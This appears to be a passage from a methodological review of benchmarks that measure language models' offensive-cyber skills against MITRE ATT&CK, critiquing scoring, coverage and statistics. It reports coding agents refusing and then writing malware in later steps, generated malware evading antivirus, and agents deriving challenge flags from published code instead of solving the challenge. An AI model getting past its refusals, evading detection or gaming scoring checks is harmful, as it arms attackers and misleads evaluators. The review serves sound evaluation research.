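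The check for Ingress Tool Transfer looks for the names of common file-transfer utilities available on the system in question. Developers use these utilities every day, so a high score shows that a model knows how to download a file. An answer could also match if it used the right utility incorrectly or mentioned it only in a warning.

String matching can also reject correct answers. On the technique for listing local user accounts, Fetterman reports that GPT-4o scored 100% on Windows and macOS and 0% on Linux. Listing accounts on Linux is a beginner's exercise, so GPT-4o probably gave an answer that wasn't on the list of accepted strings. All the scores for individual techniques are multiples of 20%, as they would be if each came from a single question asked five times. One incomplete list could therefore turn a model's score for a technique from 100% to 0%, and repeating the question wouldn't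 reveal the problem. Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that their method may reject valid solutions, although a manual check of some answers suggested reasonable accuracy.

### Comparing the events on a test machine

Besides measuring similarity, Liguori and colleagues ran both the generated commands and the reference commands on a virtual Windows 10 machine. They had installed the attack tools that many commands call and switched off the machine's main defences. The monitoring program Sysmon recorded what each command did to files, the network and the Windows registry. The researchers restored the machine to a clean state after every run and discarded events that didn't appear consistently across repeated runs.

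They then compared the two lists of events for each command. Precision is the share of the generated command's events that also occurred with the reference. Recall is the share of the reference's events that the generated command reproduced. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

All three trained models scored about 88%, and ChatGPT scored 83%. The gap is much smaller than on BLEU-4, where the trained models scored more than twice as high as ChatGPT. This supports the view that text-similarity metrics exaggerate differences in what the code does.

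But an F1 score of 88% doesn't mean that 88% of the attacks worked. Many of the recorded events in the paper's example are PowerShell loading standard Windows libraries, which happens with nearly any command. Suppose a reference command causes 100 events, 85 from starting PowerShell and 15 from the attack. A command that starts PowerShell and then fails would have a precision of 100%, a recall of 85% and an F1 score of 92%, without carrying out any part of the attack. Liguori and colleagues don't report how much the events from two unrelated commands overlap, which would have shown how much of the 88% comes from events that most commands cause.

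The method can also be too strict, because a command that achieves the same result in a different way causes different events and so loses points, just as it would in a text comparison. Bessa's manual check of the result avoids both problems, but a person has to look at every run.

### Automatic checks in a simulated company

In *SECCODEPLT*, Yang, Nie and colleagues (2024) automatically tested whether attacks succeeded. They built a small simulated company in the cloud, with an online shop, a customer database, internal users and a server that manages their accounts. The shop's web server had a well-known vulnerability. They divided an attack on the database into five categories derived from ATT&CK and wrote a success test for each.

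The model gets a goal and a command line. It enters a command and uses the output to choose its next step, for up to 40 rounds. Yang and colleagues ran 50 trials per category with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. They dropped some other open models that couldn't follow the instructions.

Claude refused 94% of trials in the category for preparing an attack and breaking in, and 90% in the category for remotely controlling a compromised machine. GPT-4o refused 8% and 10%, respectively. The two models had similar success rates in the remaining categories. Only GPT-4o completed the whole attack, and it did so rarely.

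Yang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o posed a significantly higher risk than Claude. That is fair for the products as they were, but it is little evidence of how the models' abilities compare. Claude's refusal rates of 94% and 90% left only three and five attempts out of 50, too few to estimate how well it would have done if it had not refused.

All 50 trials took place in the same simulated company, so they measure only how reliably a model can attack that particular network. The testers also supplied the malware for the remote-control channel, so a success doesn't imply that the model could have written that malware.

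### How many programs survive each stage

*Breaking the Code* (Saha, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested coding agents, which can create files, run programs and respond to errors. Its benchmark, JAWS-Bench, has three parts. The first gives the agent an empty folder and one of 182 RMCBench requests for a malicious program. The second has 100 single files of malicious code, each with a gap to fill, and the third has 180 multi-file projects, each with one function missing.

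They used seven models from five families, mainly inside the open-source agent OpenHands. The scoring has four stages, and a program reaches the last two only if a judge model considers it harmful. In the first part, where the agent has only the request to work with, the results were:

| Stage | Average of seven models | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent complied | 61% | 51% |
| The judge considered the result harmful | 58% | 49% |
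| All files parsed | 52% | not given separately |
| The program ran without errors | 27% | 28% |

Saha and colleagues define these rates as shares of all requests. On average, about 44% of the requests that the agents accepted led to a program that ran. GPT-4.1 accepted fewer requests than average but produced slightly more running programs, so its figure was 55%. Almost half of the programs that parsed failed to run, the largest loss at any stage. Checking only the syntax would have counted nearly twice as many successes.

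"Ran" means that the program started, finished without errors and returned an exit code of 0, the standard code for success. No test checks whether a supposed ransomware program encrypted any files. A program that catches its own errors and stops without reporting them would pass. The criterion can also exclude working malware that is meant to keep running, such as a program that records keystrokes until someone stops it. The true share of working attacks could therefore be lower or higher than 27%.

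In the other two parts, where the agent completes existing malicious code, the judge rated an average of 71% and 75% of the results harmful. The stronger models complied with nearly all of the single-file requests. Some of the rise may come from the code the agents were given, because the judge is given the whole folder and most of the code in it was malicious before the agent changed it. Saha and colleagues conclude instead that the stronger models fail to recognise malicious code when it is part of a larger project.

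After the agent filled the gap, 32% of the multi-file projects ran. A different language model, one without safeguards, had written these projects. The researchers checked them with a code analyser, an AI-based malware service and their own reading, but these checks don't establish that the complete originals ran. If many didn't, even perfect completions of those projects would have failed, and the 32% would understate the agents' skill.

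Attacks succeeded 1.6 times as often when a model worked inside an agent as when it answered directly. In the logs, models sometimes refused at first and then wrote the program in a later planning step. Refusal rates measured on single chat answers may therefore overstate how often coding agents refuse, and these agents now do much of the programming that people use models for.

JAWS-Bench sorts its requests by type of malicious program, such as spyware or phishing, so its results don't translate into success rates for ATT&CK techniques. If a program uses several techniques, a run without errors doesn't show which of them worked.

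### Antivirus results as a score

In *MalGEN*, Saha and Shukla (2025) generated complete malware samples and analysed them with ATT&CK. They wrote 120 descriptions of multi-stage attacks, such as collecting information about a computer and sending it out. In their system, one component splits each description into smaller tasks, a second writes code for each task, a third combines the pieces, and a fourth packages the result as an executable.

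Saha and Shukla tried every description with eight open models for both Windows and Linux, for a total of 1,920 attempts. The models had between 1.3 and 7 billion parameters, which was small even for 2025. They left out closed models because these often refuse such requests. The attempts produced 977 executable programs (51%), and the analysis found a wide range of malicious techniques in them.

Saha and Shukla submitted the programs to VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus engines, and 45.71% went undetected. They see this as a notable gap in current defences. But some of the undetected programs may be broken or harmless, in which case the engines should not flag them. A program has to work as intended to count as evading detection, and we can't tell from the 45.71% how many of the undetected programs did. VirusTotal's engines also rely mainly on signatures of known malware,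 which newly written code doesn't match. Security software that watches programs while they run might still stop the ones these engines missed.

RedCode-Gen, the part of the RedCode benchmark that asks agents to write harmful programs, treats an antivirus detection as evidence that the agent produced malware. A clean scan would therefore count as a failed attack in RedCode-Gen but as a successful evasion in MalGEN. Neither interpretation is reliable without a separate test of what the program does.

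An antivirus detection does not prove that the code works. The antivirus engine may flag a fragment of known malicious code in a program that crashes before reaching it. It may also raise a false alarm because of how a program was packaged, a common problem for people who distribute ordinary Python software as executables. But a short script that deletes backups with a standard system command may work perfectly and contain nothing that a scanner would flag.

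MalTool, a system that generates malicious tools for AI agents, uses verifiers that each test for a specific behaviour. These check the code's behaviour more directly than a scan does, but they take more work because someone has to specify what each behaviour should change on the test machine.

### From sandbox logs to technique labels

To identify the ATT&CK techniques a program uses, a researcher has to match patterns in a log of its actions to techniques, either by hand or with a set of rules. A sandbox produces the log, which records actions such as starting a process, changing a setting or opening a network connection. A new scheduled task, for example, is matched to Scheduled Task/Job (T1053). Picus produced its list of common techniques this way. According to Charan and colleagues, Picus extracted about 5.4 million actions from the malicious files, or eleven per file, and matched them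 to an average of nine techniques per file.

The log records a program's actions but not their purpose. Attackers use scheduled tasks to run code, to keep their foothold after a restart and to gain higher permissions. ATT&CK classes these purposes as three tactics. An administrator may create the same task for a nightly backup. If a rule assigns all three tactics to every scheduled task, a program that only creates one such task appears to cover three of the Enterprise matrix's fifteen tactics.

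Logs can also fail to distinguish attempts from successes. If a program requests access to another program's memory and Windows denies it, the request may still appear in the log. A rule that looks only for the request would record the technique even though it failed. This matters for MalGEN because Saha and Shukla kept their sandboxes off the network for safety, so a program meant to send data to an outside server could at most try.

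False alarms add up when a set of rules checks for many techniques. If the rules wrongly assigned each of the 227 Enterprise techniques in the current version of ATT&CK to 1% of harmless programs, a harmless program would get an average of 2.3 false labels. A researcher could measure the false alarm rate by running harmless programs, built with the same packaging tool as the generated code, through the same rules. Missed behaviour is harder to measure because a program may wait for a date or user action that never occurs in the sandbox.

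Some studies avoid these problems by labelling each program with the technique that was requested. This works only if the request was labelled correctly and the program did what it was supposed to. Charan and colleagues requested scheduled tasks on Windows under T1053.003, the ID for cron, a scheduler on Unix-like systems. Bessa labels decoding a password from Base64 as Password Cracking, but Base64 is a standard way of writing data as text that anyone can reverse without a key. All three models passed this step, so a table of results by technique would show them as having cracked a password. Bessa also labels moving to another machine over SSH, a protocol for remote logins, as Windows Remote Management, although ATT&CK has a separate sub-technique for SSH.

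## Knowledge tests and agent challenges labelled with ATT&CK techniques

Because it is hard to tell which techniques a finished program uses, several groups choose an ATT&CK technique or tactic first, then write an exam question or a hacking exercise for it. They can then break down the scores by technique without interpreting sandbox logs, but each technique's score may be based on a single question or exercise.

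### MITRE's OCCULT framework

*OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025) presents MITRE's own method for testing how much language models could contribute to offensive cyber operations. The team wanted to replace all-or-nothing exercises with tests that defenders could relate to realistic threats. The paper includes three prototype benchmarks, which the team had shown in a conference talk, *What Lies Beneath the Surface* (Kouremetis, Dotter and Byrne, 2024).

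OCCULT classifies a test along three dimensions. The capability area is the part of an attack that the test concerns, such as lateral movement. The use case is the model's role. It may advise a human attacker, work together with attack software, or act alone. The third dimension, reasoning power, covers skills such as planning and adapting to what the model finds in the network. The talk classified the three benchmarks as follows:

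| Benchmark | What the model does | Use case | Reasoning power |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACTL | Answers multiple-choice questions about an attack | Advising a human | Low |
| BloodHound equivalency | Finds valuable targets in a company's account data | Advising a human | Low |
| CyberLayer | Chooses actions in a simulated network | Working with attack software | Medium |

By this classification, none of the three requires a high level of reasoning or tests a model acting alone. They cover the lower part of the framework's range, and a high score on them is weaker evidence of danger than a reader might expect from the framework's name.

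### TACTL, the multiple-choice test

The Threat Actor Competency Test for LLMs (TACTL) sets its questions within a fictional attack written by a specialist in simulated intrusions. Software fills in details such as IP addresses and usernames at random, so models can't rely on having memorised the exact questions. The first scenario covered 46 techniques and all fourteen tactics that ATT&CK had at the time.

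Other knowledge tests cover the ATT&CK catalogue itself. In one question listed by the Stanford AIMS Lab, the model must pick the ID for System Information Discovery from four options. GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 70B all answered incorrectly. The accepted answer is the ID from the Mobile matrix, and the Enterprise technique of the same name has a different ID that isn't among the options. An attacker doesn't need to know either ID, so TACTL's scenarios are a clear improvement.

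Contamination is the presence of test material in a model's training data, and the random details protect against only one kind of it. A model that has learned which tool is the right answer to a question will still choose it after the username changes.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, was the first that Kouremetis and colleagues found to answer over 90% of the questions correctly. It scored 91.8% on a set of 183 questions, and GPT-4o scored 85.2%, according to Cyber Security News' *MITRE Details New Framework OCCULT for Managing AI Security Threats*. The difference of 12 correct answers (168 against 156) is close to the largest that chance alone could plausibly produce. On a smaller set of 30 questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 100% and Mixtral 8x22B, an older open model, scored 60%.

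In the 2024 talk, models answered 70% of the questions correctly on average. They did well on Scheduled Task/Job and badly on Permission Groups Discovery and Brute Force. In the larger set, models averaged below 50% on each of the two hardest techniques, Password Spraying and Kerberoasting. Password Spraying, a sub-technique of Brute Force, means trying a few common passwords on many accounts. In Kerberoasting, an intruder requests service tickets from a Windows network and tries to crack the passwords behind them.

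Guessing makes these low scores look better than they are. If a model knows the answer to some questions and guesses the rest at random among *k* options, the share it knows is:

share known = (score − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

If each question has four options, a model that scored 50% would have known only a third of the answers and guessed the rest. Correcting for guessing makes little difference to a score of 91.8%, which would mean that the model knew 89% of the answers.

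A low exam score on a technique doesn't necessarily mean the technique is hard to carry out. Password spraying is among the simplest attacks in the catalogue, so its low score may have more to do with how the questions were written. Scores for single techniques also rest on little evidence. Cyber Security News counts 44 techniques in the 30-question set, so some questions must cover more than one technique, and one badly written question could make several techniques look hard.

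TACTL tests whether a model can recognise the right answer. The model writes no code, so the test doesn't reach even level 2 of the seven outcomes set out earlier. It may still be a fair test of how well a model could advise someone who carries out the attack by hand. But it is probably no longer useful for comparing current models, because a model from early 2025 scored 92%, which leaves little room for later models to differ.

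### Account data and a simulated network

The second benchmark is based on BloodHound, a tool that attackers and defenders use to analyse Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions in a company network. BloodHound treats accounts, groups and machines as nodes in a graph and finds routes from an ordinary account to a powerful one.

MITRE generates a random directory and runs twelve of BloodHound's built-in queries on it, such as one that lists all groups that high-value targets belong to. The model gets the same request in plain English along with the data, about 32,000 tokens per query, and must find the answer by reading it. The score depends on how many nodes the model's answer shares with BloodHound's, and each model gets three tries.

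Cyber Security News reports that Llama 3.1 405B, then Meta's largest model, found 52.5% of the high-value targets. It scored 35% on a harder query for users who were vulnerable to Kerberoasting and had the most privileges. GBHackers' *MITRE Releases OCCULT Framework to Address AI Security Challenges* (2025) reports that Mixtral 8x22B scored 60% on the simpler tasks. Cyber Security News gives the same figure for Mixtral 8x22B on TACTL, so one of the two outlets may have mixed up the benchmarks.

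A low score here is not very reassuring, because BloodHound is free and an agent that can run it gets the exact answer without the model having to read through the data. The benchmark measures how well a model can search a long, tedious document, and poor performance at this would limit an attack only if BloodHound were unavailable.

Nguyen and Vu, of Adelaide University, tested a more practical approach, in which a model translates an English request into a database query and the database finds the answer. They intended it for defenders. They trained Mixtral 8x7B on 2,768 examples and tested it on ten tasks modelled on the BloodHound benchmark, each with five synthetic directories. Here too, valid code was much more common than correct code. Training raised the share of valid queries from 80% to 94%, but the share of correct answers rose only from 34% to 42%.

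CyberLayer, the third benchmark, simulates whole networks, including users, files and firewall rules. The model chooses among more than 60 actions based on real tools, and the simulator computes their effects. In one scenario, the model has to get from one machine to another without guidance. MITRE ran this scenario 15 times per model and counted the actions needed.

According to Cyber Security News, Llama 3.1 70B needed 8 steps and left 32 traces that a defender could find, while Cohere's Command R+ needed 34 steps and left 200 traces. GBHackers adds that an agent choosing actions at random needed 130 steps, about sixteen times as many as Llama. Because the random agent also reached the target, reaching it is by itself weak evidence of a model's skill.

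Counting traces is a first step towards measuring level 7, success against active defences. Most of the difference between the two models' counts comes from the number of steps they took, since Llama left 4 traces per step and Command R+ about 6. A raw count doesn't show how many traces a real defender would notice, which depends on the monitoring in place.

A simulator can also simulate an action's effects incorrectly. MITRE aims for skills to transfer one-to-one from the simulator to live networks, but testing this would require running the same agents in both.

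MITRE's later public comments are mostly about plans. In August 2025, Marissa Dotter and Gianpaolo Russo of the OCCULT team told Infosecurity Magazine that they were connecting models to Caldera, MITRE's software for imitating attackers, and recording how agents adapt and how visible they are to defenders. GBHackers had reported in February that MITRE would publish the TACTL and BloodHound test cases, but in August Dotter and Russo still spoke of sharing tools as a future step. Outsiders need the test cases to check the published scores or test newer models.

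### 3CB's fifteen challenges

*Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (Anurin, Ng and colleagues, 2024) tests models by having them carry out attacks. It has 15 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises that end when the agent finds a hidden string called the flag. Each challenge belongs to an ATT&CK tactic. For Persistence, the agent adds its own login key to another machine and then reads a file there. For Impact, it defaces a website.

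The agent works through a simulated terminal connected to one or more containers, small isolated systems that the software resets after every run. Anurin and colleagues wrote the challenges from scratch so that models couldn't have seen them in training. They published eleven and held back the four hardest to keep attackers from training on them and to have unseen challenges for later tests.

Anurin and colleagues report 14 models but name 15, ranging from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Llama 3.1 8B. Across 80 agent configurations, every model had at least ten attempts per challenge and configuration. The configurations were a form of elicitation, which is work on prompts and tools to get a model's best performance. For the main results, they used only the configuration that worked best for each model on each challenge.

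Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average success rate, 59%, and GPT-4o came second, though the order varied by challenge. Claude always solved the challenge of writing a program that behaves differently under a debugger, while GPT-4o solved it 43% of the time. GPT-4o solved a challenge that Claude never did, which required finding a vulnerable service and using it to run commands. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family.

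These scores are out of date, since both leading models are from 2024. Inspect Evals' *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*, a ready-made adaptation, makes it easy to run the benchmark on current models. However, the eleven public challenges have been online long enough to appear in newer models' training data, so a high score on them would no longer be reliable evidence of skill.

#### One success is enough

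Besides recording success rates, Anurin and colleagues counted a model as able to solve a challenge if it succeeded once in any configuration. They argue that this result is a lower bound on what the model can do, because a well-resourced attacker would find even better prompts.

Counting a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds is reasonable for judging risk, but it makes comparisons between models depend on the number of attempts. In 3CB, the number of runs behind a model's result on a challenge ranged from 10 to 228, with a median of 20. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in 10 runs, 64% in 20 and nearly 100% in 228 (1 − 0.95^*n* for *n* runs).

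#### Prompt format and safety filters

An agent's commands must be in a format that the surrounding software can read. Anurin and colleagues compared three formats (XML, Markdown and JSON) as a simple way to see how sensitive the models were to changes in the prompt. GPT-4o's success rate was 24.7 percentage points higher with XML than with JSON on the same challenges. The format made little difference for Claude 3 Opus and Qwen 2 72B.

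Testing only with JSON would therefore have underrated GPT-4o by a wide margin and Claude 3 Opus by very little. Other prompt changes, which nobody tried, might also have affected the results. Anurin and colleagues conclude from the variation that they hadn't reached the limit of what the models could do.

OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini solved few challenges because safety filters stopped them. 3CB counts refusals as failures, so readers can infer almost nothing about the models' ability from their low scores. A tester can't correct for this simply by searching the logs for apologies and discarding those runs, because Anurin and colleagues found that many of the models' apologies were for being unable to do the task.

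#### The statistical model

To separate the influence of the model from that of the challenge, Anurin and colleagues fitted a linear mixed-effects model. Such a model combines fixed effects, estimated separately for each item of interest, with random effects, which treat items as a sample from a larger population. Theirs has this form:

outcome = baseline + model effect + challenge effect + effect of the combination + random challenge effect + error

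The outcome is 1 if the agent finds the flag and 0 if it doesn't. The combination term allows for a model being unusually good at one challenge. The analysis confirmed that results differed greatly between challenges (χ² = 52.37 with 14 degrees of freedom, p < 0.001).

The equation includes the challenge twice, as a fixed effect and as a random effect. The fixed effects already account for all the differences between the 15 challenges, which leaves the random effect nothing to explain. The analysis therefore can't be used to generalise beyond these 15 challenges, and generalising is the main reason to include a random effect. A linear equation can also predict success rates below 0% or above 100%. Logistic regression, the usual choice for yes-or-no outcomes, avoids that.

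### How much of ATT&CK does 3CB cover?

Anurin and colleagues say that 3CB covers all categories of ATT&CK. They used version 15.1, whose techniques and sub-techniques add up to 637 entries. If every challenge tests a different entry, the coverage is:

15 / 637 = 2.4%

The benchmark covers at most 15 of the 202 top-level techniques, or 7.4%. Its coverage of all entries drops to 2.1% when measured against version 20, which has 706. The authors acknowledge the gap and invite others to help extend the benchmark to all 637 entries.

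Whether the paper's 15 challenges cover all fourteen ATT&CK tactics depends on which of its labels one uses. The table of challenges lists thirteen tactics. Privilege Escalation and Defense Evasion each appear twice, and Resource Development is missing. In the results, a challenge about signing a program, listed in the table under Defense Evasion, has the ID T1587 (Develop Capabilities), which is a Resource Development technique. Another, listed under Privilege Escalation, has the ID T1552 (Unsecured Credentials), which is a Credential Access technique. If these two challenges are classified by their IDs, the set covers all fourteen tactics.

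The same benchmark covers 93% or 100% of the tactics with no change to its contents, but about 2% of the catalogue's entries either way. Readers can't usefully interpret a coverage figure without knowing whether it is a share of tactics or of entries.

Other studies use the labels even more loosely. *From Capabilities to Performance* (2025) maps its penetration tests to "seven MITRE ATT&CK tactics", but only one, Reconnaissance, is an ATT&CK tactic. The rest include Web Exploitation, Post-Exploitation and Active Directory Attacks. These categories are sensible for penetration testing, but readers cannot compare the results with those of a benchmark that uses ATT&CK's actual tactics.

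### CritBench and the industrial matrix

Nearly all tests concern office networks, but *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested agents on digital substations, the parts of a power grid that switch and transform electricity. Of its 81 tasks, 30 involve reading configuration files and 30 analysing recorded network traffic. In the other 21, the agent interacts with a running imitation of a substation device, for example to open a circuit breaker.

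For tasks that change the device, the scoring software checks the device's internal state through a separate channel instead of relying on the agent's report. Level 5 requires this kind of verifier. However, the device is software, so the result may not apply to commercial equipment.

GPT-5.1 solved 86.4% of the tasks, averaged over three runs, and Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, solved 76.6%. The smallest model, GPT-5 nano, solved 43.3%. These averages combine runs with and without CritLayer, a set of tools that Keppler and colleagues built to handle the substation protocols. The tools made the largest difference on the live tasks:

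| Model | Live tasks solved without CritLayer | Live tasks solved with CritLayer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 60.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.3% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 39.9% | 57.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 31.2% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3.5 | 25.5% | 82.4% |

Qwen3.5 was the worst of the five models without the tools, behind even GPT-5 nano, but nearly tied for second place with them. Keppler and colleagues conclude that models know the substation standards but struggle to manipulate live systems without specialised tools. But such tools can be written once and shared. For a model that solves 98% of the live tasks with them, the remaining obstacle is writing the tools, and coding agents keep getting better at software projects of this kind.

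Keppler and colleagues map the tasks to four tactics and eight techniques of the industrial matrix, roughly a tenth of its current techniques. Some labels overstate what the tasks involve. Under Project File Infection, for example, the agent audits configuration files, an ordinary engineering job, and does not infect them. Since 60 of the 81 tasks only require reading, the overall score mostly measures how well a model understands substation data. The live tasks are much better evidence about attacks.

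### Other tests from 2026

*CyberPersistBench* (2026) tests a single part of an attack in more depth, with 203 tasks about installing malicious code and keeping a foothold. Each agent gets three attempts per task. GPT-5.6-sol completed 42.4% of the tasks in a general-purpose harness (the software that gives a model its tools and lets it act in a loop). The benchmark also scores six levels within each task, which shows where an agent fails, as a single pass-or-fail score would not. The same agent passed the first level in 74.9% of tasks, the third in 48.3% and the sixth in 44.8%, so most of its failures came early.

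In OpenAI's own harness, Codex CLI, GPT-5.6-sol completed 81 of 203 tasks (39.9%), which is lower than its score in the other harness. The reported score is 44.8%, slightly higher than in the other harness, because it leaves out 22 tasks on which safety policies blocked all three attempts.

In *Autonomous Adversary*, Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) concentrate on lateral movement. They divide two scenarios into ordered tasks, each with an explicit check, and compare agents that plan for themselves with agents that follow an expert's plan. This design can show whether an agent fails at planning or at carrying out a step, but two scenarios are a small sample of the tactic.

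Technique labels are also common in tests of defensive skills. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (2026) has models hunt for signs of an attack and sets a pass mark for each tactic. The best model reached the mark for 5 of 13 tactics, and four others reached it for none. Results by tactic are more useful to a defender than an average, because detecting one tactic well doesn't make up for missing another entirely.

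How a test scores ATT&CK labels can affect the results as much as what the models know. In CTI-REALM, agents write detection rules for an attack campaign, and the original scoring searches their output for the right technique IDs, although the agents are never asked for any. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) instead scores the technique tags on the agents' finished rules. This raised the scores of three GPT-5.6 models by 0.23 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1.

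### From one challenge to a whole technique

A solved challenge, like a working script, is stronger evidence about one procedure than about the whole technique. For example, 3CB's Persistence challenge corresponds to SSH Authorized Keys, a sub-technique of Account Manipulation. Other sub-techniques involve adding roles to a cloud account or registering a new device. An agent could do the first very well and be unable to do the others. The Persistence tactic also includes many techniques unrelated to accounts.

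A failure is even harder to generalise from than a success. A genuine success at least shows that the agent can carry out that procedure, but a single failure could be due to a lack of skill, the wrong prompt format, a safety filter or the lack of a suitable tool.

More challenges would help, but fewer than 20 can't support a claim about the whole catalogue. If Anurin and colleagues had picked their 15 challenges at random from the 637 entries and a model had solved all of them, the share of entries it could handle might still be as low as 82%, at the usual 95% confidence level. In that case, there would be over a hundred entries it couldn't handle.

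The team selected techniques using an expert's ratings of every technique for relevance and ease of simulation. Those that would require simulated human behaviour got the worst rating for simplicity. The benchmark therefore leans towards techniques that fit into a few containers, and a model could score higher or lower on the rest.

An agent may also solve a challenge without using the technique named in its label. Anurin and colleagues published a log in which GPT-4o solves the password challenge listed under Privilege Escalation. The agent examined the program in a debugger and found the flag stored as readable text. It never entered the password or gained any permissions. The log shows competent program analysis, which the label Unsecured Credentials describes reasonably well, but it is not evidence that GPT-4o could escalate privileges.

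Agents can sometimes find the flag without doing the exercise. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) describes an OpenAI evaluation from July 2026 in which most agents derived the correct flag by a method that anyone can reconstruct from the benchmark's published code. The agents kept going because they believed that the scoring software also checked how they had found the flag. It didn't, so the derived flag would have counted as a success.

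Reading the logs can catch such cases. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) does this on a larger scale, using two judge models to examine how six agents approached 240 challenges. Looking beyond the final result is still unusual. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviewed 19 papers, all of which reported success as a yes or no.

To support a claim about a technique, a tester needs several procedures for it, preferably on different systems. Atomic Red Team, an open-source library of small attack tests sorted by technique, would be a natural source. *CyberClear* (2026), a benchmark for reconstructing attacks, already retrieves the library's tests for each technique that a model identifies and selects those that suit the platform. A tester could draw five procedures at random and report that a model completed three, which is more informative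 than just marking the technique as passed.

The drawback is that the library is public. *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) warns that models may have seen the library's tests in training. A model asked to write code for one of these procedures might reproduce the library's version, so the tester would have to change the procedures enough that a memorised answer no longer works.

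## Attacks on whole test networks

An intruder who breaks into a company's network rarely starts on the machine that holds the valuable data. They have to move through other machines to reach it, and what works on each one depends on what they have already found. Researchers test this on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of several machines, or hosts. They give a model an attacker's machine and a goal, such as copying a database, and let it work out the steps. Reaching the goal counts as a level 6 result because each step has to build on earlier ones.

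### Choosing, ordering and joining techniques

Most capture-the-flag challenges call for one or two techniques, and the setting often hints at which ones. On a range, the model has to choose among many techniques, put them in a workable order and use the results of earlier steps in later ones. For example, a password found on a web server helps only if the model later tries it on the right database.

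Irregular, a company that tests frontier models, has a private benchmark called *CyScenarioBench* that distinguishes three levels: a single task, a path of several steps, and a campaign with several possible paths. According to Irregular, models commonly do well at tasks such as writing code or analysing a network, but fail when they have to put these tasks in order, choose between paths or recover from their own mistakes.

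Small error rates also add up over a long attack. If an attack has 32 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, it will complete 19% of attacks (0.95^32). If it notices every failure and gets a second try with the same odds, it will complete 92%. Real second tries do worse, since a model that lacks a skill will usually fail again. But the ability to notice and recover from errors can matter as much as skill at any one technique, and tests of isolated techniques barely measure it.

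### MHBench and the Incalmo planning layer

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, introduced MHBench, a set of test networks. It started with ten networks of 25 to 50 hosts, one of them modelled on the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. Anthropic summarised the first results, for six models. Without special software, no model did more than steal a single file from one network. With Incalmo, a layer of software between the model and the network, the models fully compromised five networks and partly compromised four.

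MHBench now has 40 networks of 22 to 50 hosts. Singer and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4 on all of them, once with Incalmo and once with a plain command line and a prompt written with an expert's help. Each version got five attempts per network, with a limit of 75 minutes per attempt:

| Result | Networks, plain command line | Networks, Incalmo |
|---|---|---|
| At least one valuable asset in at least one attempt | 3 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
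| At least one valuable asset in every attempt | 0 | 28 |
| At least half of the assets, all attempts combined | 0 | 21 |
| All of the assets, all attempts combined | 0 | 9 |

The headline figure of 37 uses the most lenient of these criteria. The gap between the two versions is enormous on all of them.

To find out why the plain version failed, Singer and colleagues compared its logs with reference solutions for some of the networks. Depending on the model and network, 47% to 90% of what it tried was irrelevant, such as attacking services that had no weakness. It also carried out 6% to 41% of tasks with incorrect commands. When an early mistake of this kind makes a break-in fail, the system also can't find the weaknesses that the break-in would have exposed. PentestGPT, another system they tested, often tried to cover its tracks on the attacker's own machine.

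With Incalmo, the model writes short Python functions instead of typing commands. These functions request five kinds of task: scanning a network, moving to another host, gaining higher permissions, searching for information and exfiltrating data. Singer and colleagues took these tasks from the stages in ATT&CK and the Cyber Kill Chain. Conventional programs that the researchers wrote in advance carry out each task, using ready-made exploits where necessary. Other programs keep track of what the model has found and work out possible routes.

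On the Equifax network, Sonnet 4 first had Incalmo scan for web servers and infect one, but that server was a dead end. It then infected another, found login details stored there in plain text, used them to reach the databases, and copied the data out through a web server. The attack on 48 databases took 54 minutes.

Sonnet 4 chose the steps, but prewritten software performed the techniques. The 37 successes are therefore evidence that the model can plan an attack from suitable building blocks, but they provide hardly any evidence that it can write the code for lateral movement or privilege escalation.

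Two further experiments help to separate planning from execution. In one, the researchers replaced the five kinds of task with 19 smaller actions, such as reading a file or exploiting a particular program. These mirror the actions in the prewritten programs, so the models had the same means available. None of the ten models succeeded on any of ten networks, which suggests that they failed at planning in such detail. The other experiment used MITRE's CyberLayer, where models reached the target with similarly small actions, but so did an agent acting at random.

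In the other experiment, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had to work out the commands for the tasks as well as the plan. When it did this for all five kinds of task, it failed on all three networks tested. When the researchers gave it one kind at a time, it showed promise at scanning, lateral movement, privilege escalation and exfiltration, but not at searching for information. This is the closest the study comes to results by ATT&CK tactic, as its main results are broken down by network.

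All of the attacks used known vulnerabilities, and nobody defended the networks. Anthropic adds that the researchers built some of Incalmo's tools with these scenarios in mind, so Incalmo would need new tools to threaten real networks.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, built a range called The Last Ones, where models work through a much longer attack chain without the kind of help Incalmo provides. The range has about 20 hosts in four subnetworks, and the goal is to steal data from a protected internal database. The institute estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, including credential theft, lateral movement and reverse engineering.

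In April 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across the ten attempts, which implies that the seven unfinished ones averaged about 18. The 30% success rate alone does not show this partial progress.

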